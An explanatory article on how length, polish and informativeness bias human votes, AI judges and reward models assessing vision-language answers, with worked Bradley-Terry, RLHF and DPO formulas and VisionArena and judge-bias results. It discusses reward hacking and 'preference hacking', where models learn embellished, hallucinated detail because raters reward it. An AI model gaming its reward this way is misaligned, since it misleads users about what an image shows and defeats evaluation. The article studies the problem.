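# How length and polish outweigh visual accuracy when AI answers about images are judged

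## How answers about images are compared, scored and used for training

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about X-rays. Few of these tasks have a single right answer that a program could check against, since one photograph allows many acceptable descriptions. Developers therefore rely heavily on comparison, in which a person or another model looks at two answers to the same question about the same image and picks the better one. They use thousands of these choices to rank the models that wrote the answers and to train new ones. But judges can favour the longer, more detailed or more confident answer even when a plainer one matches the image better, and training then passes that preference on to the new model.

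### Preference pairs, judges and reward models

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a beach with a red ball beside it and no people. One answer reads, "A brown dog on a beach, next to a red ball." Another reads, "A playful brown dog stands on a sunlit beach beside a bright red ball, ears pricked, while its owner, a man in a blue jacket, watches from the dunes." The second answer is livelier, but its claim about the man is a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. The short answer has higher visual fidelity, which is the degree to which an answer's statements about an image are true.

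If an annotator picks the shorter of two answers about an image, the two form a preference pair, with the shorter one marked as chosen and the longer one as rejected. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) write each example as a question, an image, a preferred response and a less preferred one. A judge is a vision-language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer people preferred.

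Judges usually work from a rubric. A common one lists accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and Zou and colleagues observe that only accuracy requires the image. The detail about the man in the blue jacket earns marks for depth and detail from anyone who reads the text, but loses marks for accuracy only if the judge checks the photograph. In one of their examples, the task is to name a park. One answer correctly says that the name is not visible, and the other invents a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image does not show a name.

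A reward model does a similar job with a number. Typically it is a language model with a single score in place of its text output, and developers fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the question together with the image, and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

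Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the recorded choices probable. The usual loss, in the form that Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, give for text, is the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the long beach answer 3 points and the short one 1. If the annotator chose the short answer, the loss on this pair is about 2.13, and training raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's until it is higher. If the annotator chose the long answer, the loss is only 0.13 and little changes. The loss depends only on the two scores and the annotator's choice, not on whether the chosen answer is true. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a reward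 model can therefore lower its loss by giving points for length.

More data may not fix this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, so a superficial feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

### From preferences to a policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally they optimise the language model by sampling answers from it and rating these with the reward model. The model under training is the policy. Its goal in the last step is to maximise

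average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from its starting point).

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the policy close to the model it started from, and β sets how strongly. The term is included because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

A small bias in the scores can strongly affect which answers the trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues give the known solution, in which the optimal policy writes each answer with its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the beach example, if the starting model wrote the short and long answers equally often and the reward model scored the long one 2 points higher, the optimal policy choosing between the two would write the long answer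 88% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.5. Actual training stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a second network estimates the expected score. The algorithm makes answers that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely, and caps the benefit from any one large change. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If three plain descriptions of the dog score 1 and an embellished one scores 3, the average is 1.5. The embellished answer is 1.5 above it and becomes more likely, while each plain one is 0.5 below it and becomes less likely. GRPO usually divides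 these differences by the spread of the scores before using them. The differences depend only on the reward model's scores, not on whether the man in the blue jacket is in the image.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model altogether. The solution above ties rewards to probabilities, so one can turn it round and express the reward of an answer through the policy: β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out the next step, which is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant cancels, and the loss for a pair becomes

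−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]),

where π is the policy and π₀ its starting point. In plain words, DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, pair by pair, from a fixed dataset. Whatever bias the labels hold goes straight into the policy.

The labels can also come from a model. Saito and colleagues paid about $0.05 for each comparison by GPT-4, roughly a fifteenth of an earlier estimate for a human comparison. That low price makes it attractive to have a model judge label the training pairs, but the judge's biases then pass into training as well.

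### Four properties that tend to travel together

The long answer about the beach differs from the short one in several ways at once, so studies of these preferences are easy to misread.

Length is a count of words, characters or tokens. Informativeness is how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, whether or not the additions are true. Longer answers are usually more informative, but not always. Repeating "a brown dog on a beach" three times makes an answer longer without adding information. Replacing "dog" with "Labrador" adds information, and possibly an error, without adding words. A judge can assess informativeness without seeing the image, which is how Zou and colleagues measured it. They define informativeness bias as the gap between a judge's accuracy on pairs where the more informative answer is better and its accuracy on pairs where that answer is worse.

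Polish and confidence describe how an answer is written. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as separate features that a reward model may favour, each distinct from length. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise separates a preference about length from one for needless detail or repetition, and both from a preference about hedging (cautious or uncertain wording). Length and confidence also differ, because a hedge such as "I think there may be" makes a sentence longer and less confident.

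Visual fidelity is the only one of the four that nobody can check from the text alone, and it is also the hardest to quantify. Statistical corrections such as style control separate the effect of length and formatting on votes from the strength of the model. These corrections deal with features that a script can extract, so they do not account for visual fidelity.

### Why length is a risk and also a fair sign of quality

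The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each added claim has a 30% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among them is 30% with one added claim, 66% with three and 83% with five. Real answers show a similar pattern. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of answers about chest X-rays, hallucinated answers were longer than clean ones for every model tested, and the rank correlation between length and hallucination was 0.440. A randomly drawn hallucinated answer was longer than a randomly drawn clean one about 78% of the time, so length alone separated the two groups moderately well. Length did not help identify hallucinations on narrowly targeted questions, where all answers are short.

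The error rate per claim may rise too. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested three older models on 500 photographs and found invented objects more often towards the end of a description. They doubt that length itself is the cause. When they cropped the images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt, the invented objects appeared earlier. They suggest that a model with few recognisable objects left to mention adds plausible ones. Training can weaken the link between length and hallucination. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained against hallucination had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original had at 40%.

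Preferring longer answers is not in itself a mistake. If the dog on the beach wears a collar with a legible telephone number, an answer that mentions it is longer and better. Saito and colleagues argue that verbosity should count for something when one evaluates an answer, unlike gender or race, which a fair decision should ignore. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, which covers correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. In its text-only tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times over lost to the original, so GPT-4 was evidently not just counting words. These results show what GPT-4 rewarded, which may differ from what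 a reader needed.

A toy calculation, purely an illustration with invented numbers, puts the two sides together. Let each added claim earn 1 point for looking informative. Let it be false 30% of the time, and let a false claim cost 4 points if the scorer notices the error, which happens with probability p. The expected change in score from one more claim is

1 − 0.3 × 4 × p = 1 − 1.2p.

A scorer that catches every error (p = 1) deducts 0.2 points per added claim on average, so embellishment lowers the score. If the scorer catches only half the errors (p = 0.5), each added claim gains 0.4 points on average, so ten added claims bring 4 points and about three falsehoods. The break-even point is p = 0.83, so a scorer that catches four in five errors still rewards embellishment.

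The same arithmetic shows when longer answers deserve higher scores. If only 10% of the added claims are false, the expected change in score is 1 − 0.4p, which is positive even for a perfect checker. So we can't tell whether a judge or reward model is wrong to prefer long answers without knowing how many of the added claims were true. The obvious remedy, subtracting half a point per claim, turns the earlier gain at p = 0.5 into a small loss, but it penalizes true claims as much as false ones.

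### Length bias in text-only judges and reward models

Researchers studied the preference for length in text long before they studied it in images. In an early study, Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with human choices between pairs of conversations. Both judges disagreed with people more often when people had preferred the shorter text than when they had preferred the longer one, by 32.8 percentage points for GPT-4 and 42.8 for GPT-3.5. People in that dataset also leaned towards longer answers, so the figures measure how far the judges departed from human choices in the direction of length.

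*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) controlled for content more closely than earlier work. It used a language model to rewrite answers so as to exaggerate one feature at a time, then had reward models, judges and people compare the pairs. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the one with list formatting 89.5% of the time. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness), the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with people most often over jargon and vagueness, rather than length.

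By 2026, length bias had reversed in some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where one can lengthen a correct solution without making it wrong. All five had a length bias. The oldest rewarded wordiness, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter this, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure".

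*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of chat comparisons and found that the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for each judge. The study used a single rubric, and its correlations pool cases where the longer answer deserved to win with cases where it did not. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) separated these cases by padding either the better or the worse of two answers. For five judges from 2026, padding the worse answer hardly affected accuracy, but padding the better one lowered the median from 0.97 to 0.85. The accuracy of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when the better answer was padded and fell to 0.72 when the worse one was.

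This may offer little reassurance about images. A judge can learn to mark down padding from the words alone, but the man in the blue jacket is a specific, relevant, well-phrased detail whose only fault is that it doesn't match the photograph.

Some evidence also suggests that penalizing length can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small text model with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift. This result comes from one small model trained with one reward model.

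## Human votes on image answers in VisionArena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. When the question is about an image, these votes give evidence that text-only tests can't about how people judge answers about images. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 30,000 of these image comparisons in *VisionArena*. They cover 17 models and 14,031 users and were collected from February to September 2024.

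A visitor uploads an image, asks a question about it, and reads two answers side by side. The visitor can then vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or a tie in which both are bad. The average answer was 394 tokens, or roughly 300 words, so a careful voter had about 600 words to check against the image.

Four PhD students acted as experts and labelled a sample of 516 English comparisons to check the votes. A ranking of the models from their labels correlated at 0.87 with the ranking from users' votes. On 100 comparisons that three of the experts labelled, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, excluding ties, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Users were therefore not clicking at random, but 100 comparisons are too few to tell whether they were less reliable than the experts. The experts also recorded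 which answer they preferred. If they like long descriptions as much as other people do, that shared preference will make them agree with users whether or not the descriptions are true.

### Separating style from strength

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, this time with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Style control adds terms for how the two answers look. For models A and B,

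P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γ₅z₅).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how much A's answer exceeds B's on one feature, and the matching γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. The five features are length and the numbers of bold passages, lists, headers and named entities (such as people, places and organisations, which a tagging program counts). A logistic regression finds the values of β and γ that make the recorded votes most probable.

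The length coefficient depends on whether a model does better than usual against a given rival when its answer is longer than usual compared with the rival's. Because each model has its own β, a strong model that tends to write long answers does not by itself raise the coefficient.

The size of a coefficient means little without its unit, and Chou and colleagues describe each z only as a normalised difference. The fuller definition is in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), in which the group that then ran Chatbot Arena introduced style control for text. For length it is

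z = normalize((length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)).

The fraction measures the difference in length relative to the two answers' combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. LMSYS do not define the outer step, "normalize". If it changed nothing, the difference could reach one unit only if the shorter answer were empty. More probably it divides by the standard deviation, because LMSYS say that coefficients need proper normalising before they can be compared. One unit would then be a typical gap in length between two answers.

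On that reading, if two equally strong models caption an image and their answers differ only by one unit of length, the longer answer wins about 61% of the time (σ(0.46), where 0.46 is the length coefficient for captioning). Over all questions, the coefficient is 0.27 and the longer answer wins about 57% of the time. If the outer step had no effect, an answer twice as long as its rival would win only 54% of the time in captioning and 52% overall.

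The coefficients for length, named entities and bold text vary with the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Length | Named entities | Bold text | Wins for one extra unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 57% |
| Captioning | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 61% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 59% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 57% |
| Reading text in the image | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 56% |
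| Coding | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 55% |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 55% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 55% |
| Entity recognition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 54% |

Lists and headers hardly matter, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0 throughout. Part of the difference between captioning and other kinds of question could come from the unit of length, if lengths are normalised separately for each kind of question and vary more among captions.

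Entity recognition, where the user asks who or what is in the picture, is the only category in which named entities outweigh length. Voters in this category seem to want a name. The tagging program counts names without checking them, so an invented park name raises the count as much as a correct one. Chou and colleagues call this count specificity, and it is close to informativeness.

The overall length coefficient for images is close to the one for text, where LMSYS found 0.249 for length and 0.031 or less for formatting. So adding a picture does not seem to make voters favor length much more in general, and the large effect is in open-ended requests, especially captioning. The coefficients also depend on one another. When LMSYS left length out of the text regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it absorbed part of the effect of length.

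### Which models fell

Style control changes a ranking by moving credit from β to γ. Suppose two models win equally often when their captions are equally long, but one habitually writes captions one unit longer. That model wins 61% of the votes, and the plain formula puts it 0.46 ahead. Adding the length term to the formula removes this lead.

When Chou and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 dropped in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose in most. Rankings changed most for captioning, humour and questions in Vietnamese. Before the correction, InternVL2 had looked like the best open model, ranking ninth of 17 overall and seventh in captioning, but eleventh on homework. Haiku had ranked twelfth overall and fifteenth in captioning. On 500 test questions that Chou and colleagues drew from the same site, InternVL2's answers averaged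 515 tokens, Haiku's 155 and GPT-4o's 316.

Chou and colleagues note that InternVL2 and Reka Flash write unusually long answers for models of their class. They suggest that some models may be "preference hacking", meaning that developers train them to write long or nicely formatted answers because voters like these. This would be a form of reward hacking in which human voters take the place of the reward model. The suggestion is plausible, but the only evidence is that the answers are long and that the models rank lower once length is accounted for. Training on long captions for some other reason would produce the same pattern. Chou and colleagues add that preference hacking is not necessarily bad.

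Long answers also don't make up for a weak model. On the 500 test questions, Llama 3.2 11B averaged 457 tokens and ranked fourteenth of 16 models, while the small version of InternVL2 averaged 421 and ranked last. However, GPT-4o judged these answers under an instruction to prefer concise ones, so the rankings are weaker evidence about human voters than the votes are.

### Were the captions equally accurate?

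Length affects votes most in captioning. Chou and colleagues suspect this is because most models could identify a picture's main subject and setting by 2024, so users who found nothing wrong with either description chose on style. As evidence, they cite the share of "both bad" votes, which was lower in captioning (11.33%) than in any other category.

The other categories fit this explanation fairly well. The share of "both bad" votes was 14.21% for creative writing, 18.47% for humour, 20.62% for reading text, 29.4% for coding and 31.12% for homework. Their length coefficients run in the opposite order, from 0.36 down to 0.19. Entity recognition is an exception, with the smallest length coefficient of all but a "both bad" share between 22% and 26%. This suggests another explanation, that length matters when a question has no natural stopping point. "What is this building?" has a short answer,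 and users can see when they have it, whereas a description can always be longer, and users who ask for one may reasonably want more detail. With eight overlapping categories, the data can't separate the two explanations.

These votes are also hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy because a "both bad" vote records dissatisfaction, and users are dissatisfied only with errors they notice. Someone who gets a wrong answer to a homework problem may have the right one in the back of the book, but someone who gets two 300-word descriptions of a beach has to compare dozens of small claims with the photograph, and may well miss the man in the blue jacket even though the photograph is their own. A low share of "both bad" votes could therefore mean that both captions were accurate or that both contained errors nobody caught.

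Chou and colleagues say explicitly that their benchmark measures preference, not factual accuracy. No one marked which claims in the 30,000 pairs were true. The votes show that length helps an answer win, after allowing for model strength, and that it helps most in plain description, but they don't show that longer answers won despite being less accurate.

Even the first of these results comes from a regression, not an experiment. LMSYS warn that an unobserved factor may raise both length and quality, such as a worked explanation in answer to a reasoning question. Similarly, if a description succeeds because it includes the telephone number on the dog's collar, style control would attribute some of that success to length. Refusals may also distort the estimate. A model that declines to describe a person writes a short answer and will usually lose, which raises the coefficient for length even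 though style didn't affect the vote. LMSYS said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would address these problems.

### WildVision and the leaderboards since

A second, smaller collection of votes is consistent with these results but can't settle much. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gathered 8,076 votes over 102 days on a similar website. Users chose the left answer 2,932 times and the right one 2,839 times, called 979 pairs a tie and rejected both answers in 1,326. On 100 samples, users agreed with two experts 72.5% of the time. The ranking uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and doesn't correct for style.

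An earlier Reka Flash came third of 22 models there, with 1107 points, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT (another name for LLaVA 1.6) was the best open model, with 1059. These two also wrote the longest answers on WildVision's own set of 500 test questions, averaging 181 and 165 tokens. So two model families that later dropped under style control had done well on a board without it. Yet Gemini Pro Vision averaged only 66 tokens and still ranked just above LLaVA-NeXT in the human votes, with 1061. When GPT-4o judged answers to the 500 questions, it scored LLaVA-NeXT higher, at 52 to Gemini Pro Vision's 35. The test questions are only a sample of what users asked, but people on the site may have penalized short answers less than GPT-4o did.

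A modest preference could move a model several places in WildVision's table. A 57% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 47 Elo points, and third and seventh place were 48 points apart.

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and style control has become a standard part of its method. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and the emotional tone of an answer to the list of features. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code published in 2025, includes the extended Bradley-Terry model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the web search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was the default on the other chat leaderboards, including vision. When Arena released the full history of its rankings in 2026, it included the vision rankings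 both with and without style control.

The published vision coefficients date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones Chou and colleagues compared. For text, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable over time in votes up to July 2025, which is some evidence that the preference does not depend on one generation of models.

If the overall vision board uses one length coefficient for all questions, as the overall regression in *VisionArena* does, it penalizes long captions too little and long answers to questions about who or what is in the picture too much. A board for one category avoids this problem if its coefficients come from that category's votes. Captioning now has its own board, and LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that category boards apply the usual method only to that category's conversations.

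In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the formula for its vision leaderboard and three others. Some votes now come from ordinary chats that the site turns into a comparison midway. In these, Arena found that users favoured the answer on the left and that models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from the same company. The new terms correct for both effects. Arena's user guide describes the vision leaderboard as ranking models on image understanding, but none of the corrections depends on whether an answer matches its image.

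## Judges that prefer the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it

The judge that chose the invented park name could read the photograph, since the same model answered correctly when asked directly. Zou and colleagues found similar cases. When asked for the text at the top of the left page of an open book, GPT-4o gave the correct title. As a judge, it preferred a long description of both pages that wrongly placed that title on the right-hand page. Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model, described the laptop under a sprawling cat as black. As a judge, it preferred an answer that called the laptop silver, and marked the correct answer down for not mentioning the silver colour.

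These hand-picked examples don't show how often a judge fails to penalise an error it can see. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted such cases for two judges with 7 billion parameters. They had a language model change visual details in correct answers, such as an object's colour, number or position, while keeping the wording fluent and the reasoning intact. Each judge had to choose between the original and the altered answer, and separately answer a direct question about the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of all pairs, made up of 16.4% where it answered the direct question correctly and 14.0% where it answered wrongly. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, misjudged 23.5%, with the direct question answered correctly in 14.1% and wrongly in 9.4%.

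More than half of the mistakes came from judges that answered the direct question correctly, although some of them may have guessed. The altered answers were about as detailed as the originals, so a preference for detail can't explain these mistakes. The judges apparently accepted a fluent claim without checking it.

### How much accuracy a judge loses without the image

Zou and colleagues measure a judge's use of the image with a simple subtraction:

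image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image.

They calculated it on two sets of human choices. MLLM-as-a-Judge covers ordinary tasks such as captioning and reading charts, and VL-RewardBench keeps only pairs of answers that several smaller models got wrong.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: without image | With | Score | VL-RewardBench: without image | With | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
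| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.99 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.20 on the other. Two of the LLaVA models did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

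These differences look tiny partly because a judge that guesses gets half the pairs right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a study of how training changes models' use of images, makes this point about ordinary visual questions and subtracts the score for guessing before comparing. After subtracting 50 points from each accuracy here, GPT-4o beats guessing on MLLM-as-a-Judge by 16.45 points when it sees the image and by 15.46 when it doesn't, so it keeps 94% of its advantage without the image. On VL-RewardBench it keeps only 71% (7.92 of 11.12 points). Gemini-2.5-Flash keeps 88% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 59% on VL-RewardBench. Zou and colleagues describe judges as "nearly blind" to images, which fits the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge much better than those on VL-RewardBench.

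The score also records only the net effect of the image. If the image corrects ten verdicts in a hundred and makes nine others wrong, the score is 1 point even though 19 verdicts changed. A low score therefore shows that the image did little to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the judge ignored the image.

### What the judges went by

To explain how judges could do so well without the image, Zou and colleagues needed to know which answer in each pair was more informative. They gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, but not the image, and asked it to apply the common judging rubric with accuracy removed. They told it to ignore correctness and did not allow ties.

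People who did the same task on 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from one and 94% from the other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 and 0.88. GPT-4o's labels are therefore close to what people would give with this rubric. But the rubric doesn't quite match the definition of informativeness as going beyond a minimal reply, because the prompt also asks for conciseness, so a rambling answer could count as less informative than a short one.

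People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge. In the other 32%, they preferred the less informative one, so a judge that went by informativeness would choose wrongly. Informativeness bias is the gap between a judge's accuracy on the first group and its accuracy on the second. Length bias is the same gap when the pairs are grouped by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer.

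| Judge | Accuracy where the more informative answer is better | Accuracy where it is worse | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy is the average of its two accuracies, weighted by the size of the groups:

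0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 58.0 + 8.4 = 66.4%.

A judge that always chose the more informative answer would agree with people 68% of the time without needing the image. That is higher than the score of any of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested, the best of which, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.63%. This means GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often when it had no image and was told to disregard correctness than when it had the image and was asked to pick the better answer.

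As a judge, GPT-4o mostly followed this rule. It chose the more informative answer in 85.3% of the first group and 73.7% of the second, or about 82% of all pairs, whereas people chose it in 68%. Its respectable overall score therefore depends on how rarely the rule fails in this benchmark. If the two groups were the same size, GPT-4o would score 55.8%. When Zou and colleagues discarded pairs until the groups were equal, the judges' accuracy did fall to around 55%.

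The image still influenced the judges. It helped every judge more on the misleading pairs than on the others, and removing it increased the informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Seeing the image helped judges avoid some of the errors that a preference for detail would have caused, but not enough to get most of the misleading pairs right.

### Matching the lengths of the two answers

More informative answers are usually longer, so a preference for length could produce much of this gap. GPT-4o's length bias of 32.9 is smaller than its informativeness bias of 59.0, but the effects of the two can't be separated from that comparison alone. Zou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o make the shorter answer in each pair longer by repeating points and using more words, with strict instructions to add no information. They then kept only the pairs in which the answers differed in length by no more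 than about five words.

GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6, so about three quarters remained. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B went from 52.9 to 40.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash from 40.6 to 33.7, and LLaVA-1.6-34B from 60.2 to 36.7. The results on VL-RewardBench were similar. A control that only equalises length would therefore leave most of the bias.

Padding is a crude way to match lengths because it also makes an answer worse. On a misleading pair, the right answer is usually shorter, so it gets the padding. A judge that penalizes repetition would then score the right answer lower, which would make its informativeness bias look larger than it is. The text-only judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested did lose accuracy when the better answer was padded, so the 44.6 may be somewhat too high.

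The experiment by Zou and colleagues doesn't establish their further claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. Matching the answers' lengths reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias by 14.4 points, so length may well have had an effect of its own.

### Faulty labels, harder pairs and weak judges

The measure counts human choices as correct, so people have an informativeness bias of zero by definition. But people made mistakes in these benchmarks, and Zou and colleagues corrected many labels by hand before testing the judges, though they don't report the number. One question was which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers said left. People had preferred the longer one, although its explanation places the flag to the right of the car, so explanations can evidently mislead annotators too.

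Any remaining errors will tend to be concentrated in the smaller group. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Of every 100 pairs, 32 would seem misleading, but about 7 of those would belong in the other group. Only about 3 of the other 68 would really be misleading. A perfect judge would agree with 96% of the labels in the large group and 77% in the small one, so it would appear to have an informativeness bias of 19 points.

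The same error rate would barely change the result for GPT-4o. Correcting its recorded accuracies for these errors gives about 86% and 30%, a gap of 56 points instead of the recorded 59. The change is small because GPT-4o chose the more informative answer most of the time in both groups, so moving a few pairs between them makes little difference. Errors that mostly favor one kind of answer are a bigger worry. If an annotator overlooks the man in the blue jacket and picks the longer description of the beach, every judge that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

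The misleading pairs may also be harder. Their worse answers might contain one small error among many correct details, while those in ordinary pairs might be plainly poor. Even a judge with no preference for detail would then do worse on the misleading pairs. But difficulty alone can't push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's 26.3% is far below that, so it favored something about the wrong answers, possibly their confidence as well as their informativeness. An answer that names a park, for example, also sounds surer than one that says the name isn't visible.

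A judge can also have a low bias simply because it is weak. A coin toss, for example, has an informativeness bias of zero. Phi-4-multimodal has half GPT-4o's bias, but its overall accuracy is only 59.2%. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to make the same distinction for judges that accept or reject single answers.

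The method also works on Zou and colleagues' figures if one reads each verdict as a reply to the question "Is the more informative answer the better one?" Let H be the share of "yes" verdicts when it is better (85.3% for GPT-4o) and F the share when it is worse (73.7%). With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

lean = ½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Discrimination is zero for a judge that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, and lean is zero for a judge with no preference for the more informative answer. The formulas assume that the strength of the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of pair. GPT-4o has a discrimination of 0.41 and a lean of 0.84.

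If GPT-4o kept this discrimination but had no preference for the more informative answer, it would score about 58% on both groups. Its informativeness bias would disappear, but its overall accuracy would fall by about 8 points, because people on this benchmark usually prefer the more detailed answer too. GPT-4o either cannot or does not usually recognise when the more detailed answer is the wrong choice.

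### BIRCH and two simpler remedies

Zou and colleagues tried three ways of getting judges to use the image, each of which first turns some of its content into text. In the simplest, the judge model writes a caption and then refers to it when judging. With GPT-4o, this slightly lowered accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, from 66.45% to 65.79%. A caption includes only the details the model selects. In the park example, it left out whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented name.

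In a second approach, the judge answers the question itself and uses its answer as a reference. This works in the park example, because the judge's own answer is that no sign gives the park's name. It fails when a candidate answer contains a correct detail that the reference leaves out. In one pair, the question asked for the make of a car, and the reference was only "Volkswagen". One candidate answer added that the car was probably electric or hybrid, since it had a charging cable plugged in. Gemini-2.5-Flash rejected this answer as speculative, although people had preferred it.

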